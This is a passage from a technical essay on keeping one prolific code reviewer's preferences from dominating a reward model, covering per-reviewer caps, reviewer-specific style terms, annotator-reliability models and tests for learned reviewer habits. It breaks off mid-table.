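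They learned a weight for each example, or a rule that calculates a weight from the text, but not a weight for each person. A rule based on text could in principle give less weight to A's remarks about `return None` without changing the weight of the warnings about double charging. With one weight per reviewer, the invented project would have only ten numbers to learn, but all of A's comments would gain or lose weight together. Neither approach limits A's share of the total weight unless the developer adds a cap. If A labels the target set, the search will reward agreement with A.

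A learned weight also isn't a rating of the source, since a low weight for reviewer D could simply mean that D's comments duplicate C's. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) learned weights for pairs of data sources with GPT-2. The learned weights beat uniform ones when one source was deliberately corrupted. In a multilingual task, however, the method with the lowest test loss did not come closest to the intended mix of sources.

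One target set may be too narrow for a project that cares about both correctness and readability. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) weights reward-model data using several validation sets and looks for weights where no measure can improve without making another worse. One of its three training sources is scored for coherence, one for verbosity and one at random. With separate target sets for faults and style, a code review project could at least check whether A's comments help with one and hurt the other.

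### Combining expertise with a cap

A project can limit A's total influence and still give more weight to A's better-informed comments. One way is to rank A's comments by A's package ownership when they were posted and keep only the top 1,500. This fixed budget gives A no extra influence over B, whatever the ownership figures are. The ranking should use package ownership because review ownership across the whole repository may mostly reflect how long A has been there. Ranking changes the mix of subjects, so the gap of −1.20 would hold only if return statements come up equally often in the comments that are kept.

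The ranking may matter less than the size of the budget. The email experiments compared five ways to choose ten emails per sender under privacy noise, and choosing the longest emails lowered perplexity by less than 0.3 points compared with choosing at random. However, none of the five methods used expertise.

The alternative is to apply experience weights to everyone's comments and then cap each person's total:

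```python
def cap_totals(reviewers, weights, limit):
    totals = {}
    for r, w in zip(reviewers, weights):
        totals[r] = totals.get(r, 0) + w
    return [w * min(1, limit / totals[r])
            for r, w in zip(reviewers, weights)]
```

With weights of $e^x$ and a limit of 1,500, A's total falls from 8,244 to 1,500 and B's from 1,743 to 1,500. The other eight people keep a combined 3,727, so the gap is $\ln(1500/5227) = -1.25$. If the project instead cuts A to 1,500 comments before applying the weights, the weights raise A's total back above the limit, to 2,473, and the gap shrinks to −0.79.

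Weighting comments first and then capping each reviewer's total seems the better default. A regular reviewer's comments still count for more than a newcomer's, which the evidence on useful comments supports, but A's experience no longer adds to A's total. None of Lin and colleagues' 16 models included a cap per reviewer, so the case for this order rests on arithmetic.

### When only one person knows the code

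Sometimes the dominant reviewer is the only person qualified to review a module. Suppose the payments project has five modules and A wrote 1,000 comments in each. Only A understands the payment gateway, and the other nine reviewers wrote only 50 of their 5,000 comments there. If A last worked on the gateway two years ago, a project-wide cap that keeps A's latest 1,500 comments may remove every expert comment on that module.

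Down-weighting is less drastic, but it still reduces A's 1,000 gateway comments to the weight of 300. The table compares it with two kinds of per-area cap. The gaps are for the dispute about return statements, assuming the model learns a separate preference for each part of the code.

| Rule for A's comments | Weight in the gateway | Weight elsewhere | Gap in the gateway | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
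| No cap | 1,000 | 4,000 | +3.00 | −0.21 |
| 1,500 across the project | 300 | 1,200 | +1.79 | −1.42 |
| In each module, 30% of colleagues' total | 15 | 1,485 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 300 per module, gateway exempt | 1,000 | 1,200 | +3.00 | −1.42 |

The project-wide cap reduces the influence of A's expertise without removing the influence of A's taste, since A's comments still outweigh everyone else's in the gateway by six to one. A limit relative to colleagues loses much more of the expertise. It gives A the same 23% overall share as the project-wide cap but counts 1,000 expert comments as 15. Exempting the gateway preserves all of A's knowledge of it, along with A's views on return statements. If the model applies one style preference everywhere, the exemption narrows the overall gap from −1.20 to $\ln(2200/5000) = -0.82$.

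I think it is best to separate comments by subject inside the exempt module. The project would keep A's gateway comments about faults at full weight and leave out A's style comments there, because nine colleagues can judge a return statement as well as A can. The model would then learn style mainly from the other four modules. Someone has to sort the comments, and a mistake could discard a warning about double charging, so the discarded comments are worth checking by hand.

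Files with only one expert may be common. Hajari and colleagues counted the files in five large projects that at most one active developer had ever changed or reviewed. These made up 33% of files on average, ranging from 22% in Roslyn to 46% in CoreCLR. The figures include abandoned files that no active developer knew. They understate the problem by counting anyone who has reviewed a file once as knowing it. They may also overstate it, because a person who knows the neighboring files may be able to review one they have never seen.

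Area caps also need well-chosen areas, and CODEOWNERS files are often too coarse to define them. The median file in Lulla and colleagues' data has only two rules, and the most common patterns after the catch-all rule cover things like documentation and workflow settings. Top-level directories are usually a better starting point. An overall limit is still necessary, because a reviewer who reaches a limit of 300 in each of twenty directories has the influence of 6,000 comments.

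### Long comments and second accounts

A cap on the number of comments doesn't limit their length. Suppose A's comments average 60 tokens (the words or word pieces a model processes) and everyone else's average 20. With the cap of 1,500, A has 23% of the comments but 47% of the tokens. If a model is trained to write comments with a loss summed or averaged over all tokens, nearly half its training signal would come from A. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this problem, because each pair contributes one term to the loss however long the comment is.

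Common training code can introduce the imbalance by default. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the usual setting favors longer sequences, and recommends checking whether the code averages over all tokens in a batch at once or within each sequence first. *LongAlign* (2024) corrects for length by averaging within each sequence.

This correction also has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that averaging within each sequence gives every token of a short sequence a larger gradient. In a review dataset, a three-word request to rename a variable would count as much as a paragraph on why a retry can charge a customer twice. To cap each reviewer's influence, I would still average within each comment, so that the reviewers' stated shares match their actual influence, and remove trivial remarks separately.

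Second accounts weaken every rule except raw counts. If A's comments were split evenly between two accounts, each account would get its own allowance of 1,500, and the gap would shrink from −1.20 to −0.51 under the cap, from −1.03 to −0.69 with square-root weights, and from −2.20 to −1.50 with equal weights. Each reviewer's accounts therefore need to be merged before any cap is applied.

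## Modelling individual reviewers inside the reward model

Reweighting changes how much A's comments on return statements count, but the model still has to fit a single score to people who disagree. The alternative is to record who wrote each comment and let the model learn a separate adjustment for that person. A's adjustment can then account for A's taste during training, and the project uses only the shared score afterwards.

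### A shared score and a term for each reviewer

Write $r(q,c)$ for the shared score of code $c$ on task $q$. Reviewer $j$'s own score adds a term for matters of style:

$$r_j(q,c) = r(q,c) + b_j \cdot f(c)$$

Here $f(c)$ is a short list of numbers that describe the code. One might be 1 if the function ends in a redundant `return None` and 0 if it doesn't, and another might be the fraction of names that are abbreviated. The list $b_j$ holds reviewer $j$'s taste on each of them. The probability that $j$ prefers $c^+$ to $c^-$ is then

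$$P_j(c^+ \succ c^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-) + b_j \cdot [f(c^+) - f(c^-)]\big)$$

Partial pooling comes from a penalty on the reviewer terms. If reviewer $j(i)$ made the judgement in pair $i$, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log P_{j(i)}(c_i^+ \succ c_i^- \mid q_i) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j \lVert b_j \rVert^2$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how far reviewers' tastes can differ, in points of score. A small $\tau$ holds everyone close to the shared score. A reviewer with few comments stays close to it in any case, because a few pairs can't outweigh the penalty. In PyTorch, with every $w_i$ at 1:

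```python
def reviewer_loss(shared_gap, style_gap, reviewer, taste, tau, n_pairs):
    # taste has one row per reviewer and one column per style feature
    gap = shared_gap + (taste[reviewer] * style_gap).sum(dim=1)
    penalty = taste.pow(2).sum() / (2 * tau**2 * n_pairs)
    return -F.logsigmoid(gap).mean() + penalty
```

`n_pairs` is the size of the whole training set, which keeps the penalty in proportion when the loss comes from a small batch.

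The reviewer's term has to depend on the code, because a constant for each reviewer, such as "A is strict", would add the same amount to both versions and cancel. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) proves a slightly broader result for ratings of chatbot answers. The method gives each rater an offset and a slope, which convert the reward model's score into that person's rating on a scale from 0 to 100. As long as the slopes are positive, these adjustments never change which of two answers scores higher. In the experiment, the model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly with or without them.

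Raj's results are still useful evidence on pooling. Across 1,394 raters, using a single conversion for everyone gave a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.73, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.33. Partial pooling beat the single conversion once a person had given five ratings, while separate fits required 20. With about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the single conversion. Partial pooling improved predictions for only 72% of raters and made them worse for the rest, since it pulls estimates for people with unusual views and few ratings towards the average.

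The ranking method BARP has a term closer to reviewer taste, which adds each judge's bias towards a group of items to the difference in scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) included BARP in a comparison on two public datasets, where it beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by less than 0.2 percentage points. The judges were guessing ages from photographs and rating how hard passages were to read, so strong personal tastes may have been rare.

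### The return-statement dispute with reviewer terms

In the dispute over return statements, A's 250 pairs favor a single return and the colleagues' 250 favor early returns. We assume the only style feature is whether a function has a single return. The table gives the gap in the *shared* score, where a positive number means A's style scores higher.

| Allowed spread of tastes, $\tau$ | Gap, raw counts | Gap, experience weights |
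|---|---|---|
| 0 (one score for everyone) | 0 | +0.41 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −2.75 | −2.70 |

With $\tau$ at 1, the shared score clearly favors what nine of the ten reviewers want. Experience weighting puts extra weight on A's requests but hardly changes the score, because A's own term, +6.4 with raw counts, already accounts for nearly all of them. The colleagues' terms lie between −0.5 and −1.3.

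The review log doesn't directly show the right value of $\tau$. For ratings, Raj estimates it by taking the variance of the separate estimates and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. That doesn't work here because a reviewer who always asks for the same thing has an infinite separate estimate. It is more practical to try several values and compare the loss on held-out pairs.

The method does much worse with `return None`. Only A has expressed a view on it, so the data fit equally well whether the preference belongs to A or to the whole project. If only the reviewer terms carry a penalty, the cheapest solution puts the entire preference in the shared score. If the shared preference carries a similar penalty, with its own spread $\tau_0$, the fraction that stays in the shared score is

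$$\frac{\tau_0^2}{\tau_0^2 + \tau^2}$$

Equal spreads would split A's taste in half. That split comes from the developer's settings, not from evidence about reviewers B to J. Their approvals of functions that contain `return None` are weak evidence, because a reviewer may approve a line without noticing it. One way to use these approvals is to add low-weight pairs in which B to J are indifferent, with a target probability of one half.

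The choice of features matters as much as the penalty. If $f(c)$ were the full output of a language model, A's term could also absorb A's warnings about double charging, and dropping the term would discard them. The features should cover only things that colleagues can judge as well as A can, such as naming, layout and return statements, so that faults stay in the shared score.

### Averaging over the reviewers at the end

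After training, the project needs one score that doesn't depend on who reviews the code. The general form is an average with a chosen vote $\pi_j$ for each reviewer, where the votes add up to 1:

$$\bar r(q,c) = r(q,c) + \sum_j \pi_j\, b_j \cdot f(c)$$

If each reviewer gets an equal vote in the return-statement example, the reviewer terms cancel and the average is the shared score, −2.75. In a neural network the terms may not cancel exactly, so calculating the average is safer than deleting them. Votes in proportion to comment counts would give a gap of −0.02, nearly the same as the 0 from the model without reviewer terms. Reviewer terms therefore don't protect against the original imbalance if the final average restores it.

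*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the sampling scheme and the loss otherwise impose a voting rule. Setting $\pi_j$ explicitly replaces that rule. For instance, a project could give all the votes on a module to the people who know it and defend that choice openly.

Averaging scores also gives a different result from averaging probabilities. A gap of −2.75 corresponds to a 6% chance that a typical reviewer prefers A's style. Averaging the ten people's individual probabilities gives 13%, which is closer to the actual share of one in ten. The average probability better predicts how a randomly chosen reviewer would react, though the average score is convenient for training another model.

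### Models that estimate each reviewer's reliability

A larger body of work assumes instead that one version really is better and that people differ in how well they recognize it, so disagreement counts as error.

The usual starting point is *CrowdBT*, a 2013 model for rankings by paid crowdworkers. Let $d$ be the score of the first version minus the score of the second. Reviewer $k$ reports the better version with reliability $\eta_k$ and reverses the answer otherwise:

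$$P_k = \eta_k\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d)$$

At $\eta_k = 0.5$ the answers carry no information, and at 0 they are always reversed. According to Shejole and colleagues, CrowdBT needs a set of questions with known answers to start its reliability estimates.

A second family gives each person a *precision* $\gamma_k$, which multiplies the gap. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use

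$$P_k = F(\gamma_k\, d), \qquad \gamma_k > 0$$

where $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ or the normal distribution's equivalent. The two models treat obvious cases differently. For a gap of 6 points, a CrowdBT reviewer with $\eta_k = 0.9$ still gets the answer wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer with $\gamma_k = 0.5$ is wrong 27% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 5% at a gap of 6. Precision therefore suits honest uncertainty over close calls, and CrowdBT suits carelessness.

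A precision can't describe someone who consistently prefers the worse version. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow the multiplier to be negative:

$$P_k = \sigma(\alpha_k\, d), \qquad -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

A positive *signed trust* $\alpha_k$ means that the person's choices agree with the score, and a value near zero means they are uninformative. A negative value reverses the person's choices, so someone who is consistently wrong becomes a useful source. Shejole and colleagues use the same equation and learn the scores and the reliabilities together. Their algorithm alternates between updating each person's reliability from how well their choices match the current scores and updating the scores with those reliabilities.

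The last group applies the idea to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability $v_i$ that each label is correct. If the current model gives probability $p_i$ to the choice that annotator $k$ made,

$$v_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

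Training then gives weight $v_i$ to the recorded choice and $1 - v_i$ to its opposite, and $\eta_k$ becomes the average $v_i$ over annotator $k$'s labels. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, $v_i$ is 0.985 if the model gives their choice a probability of 0.88, and 0.55 if the model gives it 0.12. The calculation needs only a probability for each pair, so it would also work for a reward model.

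Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, drop the annotator and give every comparison its own reliability $w_i$ (here a reliability between 0 and 1, and not a weight on the loss):

$$P_i = w_i\,\sigma(d_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-d_i)$$

A penalty keeps most $w_i$ at exactly 1 and lowers only those that the model contradicts strongly.

### What the tests found

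None of these tests used code review. Most used simulated annotators or questions with a correct answer, so they show how well the methods find mistakes but give little evidence of how they handle differences in taste.

Shejole and colleagues used two sets of human judgements. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, making 250,249 comparisons in total. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 comparisons of reading difficulty.

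| Method | Faces ordered correctly | Passages ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Joint learning | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset's publishers had already removed people who failed easy questions. The gain became much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. In another simulation, they spread the same 25,000 comparisons over more and more workers, and every method got worse. Both datasets had a fixed list of items, each with its own score, whereas a reward model has to score code it has never seen.

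Hosseini and colleagues do train a network that scores new cases. They simulated experts who compared recordings of robot movements. In a task that involved pushing an object into a hole, three experts were reliable and one always gave reversed answers. Ordinary training hardly ever succeeded, while training with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. On a walking task, signed trust also scored higher than a CrowdBT-style model built on the same network.

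With signed trust, reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't determine which version is right. This matters a great deal when a few reviewers dominate the dataset. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting with all scores equal and all trust values equal, which lets the majority set the direction. This found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed, but the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three reversed. Starting from large random scores found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even when most experts were reliable.

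Xie and colleagues' main result is a theorem that estimating each person's precision gives more accurate scores from a large sample than treating everyone alike, provided that people differ in precision and the equation is correct. They justify the equation with couriers who judge how hard a delivery route is, and attribute the couriers' disagreements to expertise rather than preference. That assumption is reasonable for a comment warning about double charging, but not for one about return statements.

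The DPO papers come closest to current practice. On a dataset with 227 human annotators who often disagreed, the method of Cao and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a smaller Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Another language model judged their responses against a reference model's, and the win rates were corrected for length. The results show that the reweighting helped, but not that it identified the right people as unreliable. The main experiments used data without annotator names and treated all the labels as one person's.

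Luo and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons. At 30%, the model trained with ordinary DPO won only 34.5% of contests against one trained on the original labels, while their own method won 55.1%. However, these reversals were random, unlike a reviewer's taste. In a separate simulation, they tied the reversals to a feature unrelated to the true preference, which is much closer to A's habit. Their method did better than all its competitors, reducing the overall error from 0.666 to 0.526, but it still learned most of the bias. The part of the error due to learning the wrong direction fell only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 with the true labels.

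They also prove a limit on what one label can reveal. Even someone who knew the true score gap $d$, and had no prior reason to suspect a label, would misjudge whether it was reversed with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

That is 12% for a gap of 2 points and 40% for a gap of 0.41. Two code datasets do have several judgements per item. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three developers independently labelled the same 60 reviews written by an AI agent. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), three experts judged each pair of Python solutions. Neither paper tests reliability-weighted training, but either design would suit such a test better than an ordinary review log.

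### Consistent taste looks like reliability

A reliability model gives more weight to reviewers whose choices it can predict. Reviewer A asks for the same thing every time, so A's choices are easy to predict once the shared score starts to move towards A's taste. A colleague who weighs each case separately is harder to predict and so looks noisier.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem with chatbot ratings. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can give the same rating when asked again, so repeating the question doesn't reveal that they are applying different criteria. Removing the least consistent annotators can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

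The model also measures reliability circularly, against a consensus that the same people helped to form. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a simple weight of this kind, updated after each vote according to the outcome. With simulated annotators, the weight barely improved on a majority vote. An older method that jointly estimates the true labels and each person's error rates did clearly better. Reliability estimates can therefore help despite the circularity, at least when each item has a correct label, as these products did.

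### How reweighting can lock in A's taste

A project might reasonably estimate reliability separately for each kind of question, since A may know the payment gateway far better than anyone else without having better judgement about layout. Hosseini and colleagues list reliability that varies with the situation as a natural extension of their model. In the return-statement dispute, however, separate estimates lead to a bad outcome.

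Suppose experience weights give A 60% of the weight on this question, so the first fit assigns A's style a probability of 0.60. Everyone starts with a reliability of 0.90. Each round applies Cao and colleagues' update and then refits the probability.

| Round | Probability that A's style is better | Score gap | A's reliability | Each colleague's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | +0.41 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
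| 1 | 0.62 | +0.48 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 | +0.97 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.83 | +1.57 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.95 | +2.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.997 | +5.68 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the first round, the fitted score agrees with A slightly more often than not, so A's reliability rises and the colleagues' falls. The next fit therefore favors A more strongly, which lowers the colleagues' reliability further. By the fourth round it has fallen below one half, so their 250 requests for early returns count as evidence *for* a single return. The final model fits the data perfectly by treating the nine colleagues as always wrong. Treating A as always wrong would fit equally well, and the model reached the first solution only because A had more weight at the start.

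Giving each reviewer a single reliability across all subjects avoids this runaway. If return statements make up 5% of everyone's comments and the reviewers agree on the rest, the colleagues' reliability can't fall below 0.95. The updates then settle with every reviewer's reliability close to 1 and the gap back at +0.41. This is less harmful, but it corrects nothing. The reviewer terms gave −2.70 from the same weighted data because they can represent A as having a different preference.

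Capping A's total weight changes which side the reward model locks in. With 75 of A's pairs against 250, the same updates drive A's reliability towards zero and turn A's requests into evidence for early returns. That matches the majority's view in this dispute, but with far more confidence than the data justify. The same effect could be dangerous in the gateway module. If nine colleagues who don't know how timeouts behave keep approving retries without a request key, the model will treat A's warnings as errors and may reverse them. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting source can override valid minority views. Every expert in their experiments also had the same number of comparisons, so the view held by most people had most of the data. In a code review dataset, the outcome depends on which view has most of the training weight, however many people hold it.

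Stopping after one or two rounds limits the damage, as does holding reliabilities at values set from outside evidence, such as how often a reviewer's fault reports led to a failing test. For questions of style, it is better not to estimate reliability at all.

### How much overlap separates taste from subject area

Suppose A is the only reviewer of the gateway and B the only reviewer of the database. If the gateway's comments favor a certain structure, that may be because gateways need it or because A likes it. For any preference $g(c)$ that applies only to gateway code,

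$$r(q,c) + b_A \cdot f(c) = \big[r(q,c) + g(c)\big] + \big[b_A \cdot f(c) - g(c)\big]$$

If the reviewer term is flexible enough to represent $g$, the two versions predict exactly the same choices from A, so more comments from A can't distinguish between them.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to determine the scores and the signed trust values, apart from their overall scale and direction. The comparisons must link all the items, and the experts must also be linked, in both cases either directly or through others. Two experts are directly linked only if both have judged at least one identical pair whose versions differ in true score. Ten reviewers therefore need at least nine links, which could all run through A. This minimum assumes an unlimited number of labels and a model with one trust value per person and no separate tastes.

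To separate a reviewer's taste from the effect of the subject area, at least two people have to judge the same choice in the same area for each style feature, and a third is needed to show which of the two is unusual. As a rough estimate, if a reviewer picks a style 80% of the time and colleagues pick it 20% of the time, about 20 judgements on each side will usually reveal the difference. At 60% and 40%, it takes about 100 on each side. Both estimates assume independent judgements and apply to one feature in one area.

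Reviewers don't always have to judge the same pull request. Two people who review different functions in the same module, each with a redundant `return None`, provide nearly the same information if the shared score treats the functions alike. The robot experiments relied on this kind of link, since no two experts judged the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover that case. Their experts also judged similar material, whereas software projects assign reviewers by area, often through a CODEOWNERS file.

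Code review produces little overlap between reviewers by default. Many changes have only one or two reviewers. When two people comment, the author may have revised the code in between, so they judge different versions. A preference pair exists only where somebody objected, so if reviewer A asks for a deletion and reviewer B would have left the line alone, the log contains only A's view.

### What to do without overlap

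The first step is to count how many judgements each reviewer has made on each style feature in each module. A table of these counts will show which tastes can be identified from the data. In the payments project, the table for return statements might have several reviewers in four modules and only reviewer A in the gateway.

In that case, the model should use a single value of A's taste for all five modules. It can estimate that value from the four shared modules and subtract it in the gateway, where nobody else has commented. This assumes that A's taste doesn't change with the subject, which is plausible for return statements but less so for something like error handling.

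When reviewers don't overlap on a feature, more modelling won't show whether a preference is shared or personal. The project can train the model twice, once with the preference entirely in the shared score and once with it entirely in the reviewer's term. If both models rank real code the same way, the project can leave the question open. If they don't, the preferences behind the differences need a second opinion, and the project can either seek one or leave those pairs out.

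Reliability models need an outside reference for a similar reason. A few dozen pairs with known answers, such as a fix that makes a failing test pass, can set the direction of the score so that it doesn't depend on who holds most of the weight. The pairs should come from several modules, and A shouldn't be the only person who chooses them. Reliability estimates then make sense for faults, which people can be right or wrong about. For style, the better default is reviewer terms with an equal vote for each person, plus a cap for the preferences that the terms can't separate.

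## Testing whether a reward model has learned one reviewer's taste

Caps and reviewer terms should reduce A's influence, but finding out how much of A's taste the model has learned anyway requires testing the trained model, because the training weights don't measure it. The test that takes the least work needs no retraining, so it makes sense to start with it.

### Accuracy by comment and by reviewer

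A reward model's *accuracy* is the fraction of test pairs in which it gives the preferred version the higher score. Suppose the payments project's model has an accuracy of 90% on A's test pairs and 60% on those of each of the other nine reviewers. A wrote half the comments, so accuracy per comment is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. The average over the ten people is (90 + 9 × 60)/10 = 63%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model, at 60% for A's colleagues, is far less useful to them than a reader would expect from the 75%.

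The test pairs should come from pull requests that were not used in training, because comments on the same pull request often concern the same code. This leaves few test pairs for the quieter reviewers. If the project sets aside a tenth of its comments, F has 24 test pairs, and an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The nine colleagues have 500 pairs between them, so the margin for the group is about four points.

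The model may predict A better than the others simply because A comments on more predictable matters, so it helps to know how often reviewers agree with each other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the paid labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each labeler picks the majority's choice with the same probability $p$, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so $p$ is about 0.84. A model that always knew the majority's choice would then match an individual labeler 84% of the time. If the payments reviewers disagreed as much as that, a model that matched A 90% of the time would probably have learned something specific to A.

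### Geva's experiments on annotator habits

The other tests follow experiments in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) on datasets that paid annotators wrote. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. A few people wrote most of the examples, especially in the two question datasets.

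Geva and colleagues first gave the language model BERT each example along with its annotator's identity. This helped, which shows that the answers depended on who wrote the question.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

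The gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two are statistically significant.

They then trained BERT to name the annotator from the text alone. For the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, it reached an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines precision, how often the model is right when it names a person, with recall, the share of that person's examples it finds.) Naming that person every time would score only 0.39. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five annotators of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those of MNLI. A project that repeats this test needs to calculate the same baseline, because naming A every time in the payments project would score 0.67.

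The last experiment tested BERT on examples from people it hadn't seen in training and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of less active annotators. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases. Results for single prolific annotators were also mixed, and a recognizable style doesn't always make someone hard to predict. BERT could easily recognize the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but holding that person out lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs.

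Accuracy on a new person also depends on how hard that person's examples are. To separate this from the effect of the person being new, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into training, and removed other examples to keep the training set the same size. If the examples were simply hard, adding a few of them to training shouldn't have helped much. Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all the top annotators of the two question datasets, but hardly changed for MNLI. Geva and colleagues think MNLI may have been less affected because it is much larger and its examples are spread more evenly across annotators.

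Later work partly supports these findings. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found that a model could overfit to annotators' habits in a dataset of questions about videos, and also recommended using different annotators for training and testing. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 people and described its results as a replication, but the effect was much smaller. In six of seven comparisons, splitting the data by annotator changed accuracy by less than one point, and in the seventh it raised accuracy.

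Which annotators the model learned from mattered more than whether it was tested on new ones. Malaviya and colleagues looked for signs of low effort, such as copying phrases from the passage. In six of the seven comparisons, training on the third of annotators with the strongest signs gave accuracy 0.6 to 3.5 points lower than training on randomly chosen annotators. They also limited each person to 32 questions, under 3% of the total. That may be why testing on new annotators made so little difference, though they also used a stronger model than Geva and colleagues did.

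In all of these datasets, the annotators wrote the text that the model read, whereas a reward model for code reads what the code's author wrote. A classifier might name A correctly just by recognizing the payment gateway, which A usually reviews. The recognition test is therefore informative only within modules that several people review. Geva's experiments are a much closer parallel for a model that scores review comments, which reviewers write.

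### Held-out-reviewer tests

In a *held-out-reviewer test*, the project trains the model without one person's comments and then checks how well it predicts that person's judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks of their labelling.

The InstructGPT paper tested whether its reward models generalized to new labelers by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, with three random seeds. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of held-out labelers, against 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. This is reassuring for that team of around 40 contractors, who passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions. It is weaker evidence about a project where one person supplied half the data,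 since none of the five groups consisted of a single dominant labeler.

With ten reviewers, the test requires training ten models, each without one reviewer's comments. Holding out F removes 2.4% of the training data, but holding out A removes half, and that alone could lower accuracy. A fair comparison for A uses a second model trained on 5,000 comments drawn from all ten reviewers, about 2,500 of them A's. Both models then predict the same unseen test pairs.

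Suppose the model trained without A predicts 62% of A's choices and the comparison model predicts 88%. The 26-point difference comes from something in A's comments that the colleagues' comments lack. The project can then repeat Geva's last experiment by replacing 500 of the colleagues' comments with 500 of A's. If accuracy rises to 80%, A's judgements are easy to learn and weren't just difficult cases.

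That still doesn't show what the model learned from the 500 comments. Requests to delete `return None` would produce a jump, but so would warnings about double charging if only A knows how the gateway handles timeouts.

### Retraining without A

A *removal test* uses the same model trained without A, but checks how it ranks code in general. It works best on the code that the reward model will eventually rank, such as several solutions to the same task from the company's coding model. The full model and the one without A both score every pair of solutions, and the project counts the pairs that the two models rank differently.

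Some pairs would change order after any retraining, because a new random starting point can change a model's answers by itself, as Byrd and Lipton found. The removal test therefore needs two controls: a model retrained on all the comments with a new seed, and a model trained after removing 5,000 comments at random. If the new seed reverses 8% of pairs, random removal reverses 11%, and removing A's comments reverses 19%, then about 8 of the 19 points are due to A in particular. Averaging scores over several training runs in each condition would make the comparison more precise.

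The reversed pairs are more informative than the percentage. If a project sorts them by the size of the change, the first hundred might mostly concern return statements, or perhaps retries and timeouts. The project can also discover habits of A's this way that nobody had thought to test.

Removing A is useful as a test, but a large change doesn't mean the model without A is better, and removing A permanently may make it worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that attempts to filter its preference data generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement rates didn't help, and even low-confidence labels were better to include than to omit.

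### Pairs of equivalent code

The most direct check for a particular habit is a *paired style test*. The project takes a few hundred functions, writes a second version of each that behaves identically but differs in one habit A enforces, and scores both versions with the reward model. A script can add `return None` to the end of functions that lack it. Changing early returns to a single return takes more care, and the project should run its tests on both versions.

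```python
from statistics import mean, stdev

def habit_gap(score, pairs):
    # each pair: the task, code in A's style, equivalent code in the other style
    gaps = [score(q, a) - score(q, other) for q, a, other in pairs]
    return mean(gaps), stdev(gaps) / len(gaps) ** 0.5
```

The function returns the average gap and its standard error. An average of 0.8 means the model gives A's style a probability of about 69%. The model may have had some of that preference before it saw any review comments, so the same pairs should also go through the model trained without A. A gap of 0.1 in that model would mean that A's comments account for nearly all of the preference, while a gap of 0.7 would mean that they account for very little.

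It is also worth comparing the habit with a real fault. Suppose the model gives these scores to four versions of the `charge` function:

| | Without `return None` | With `return None` |
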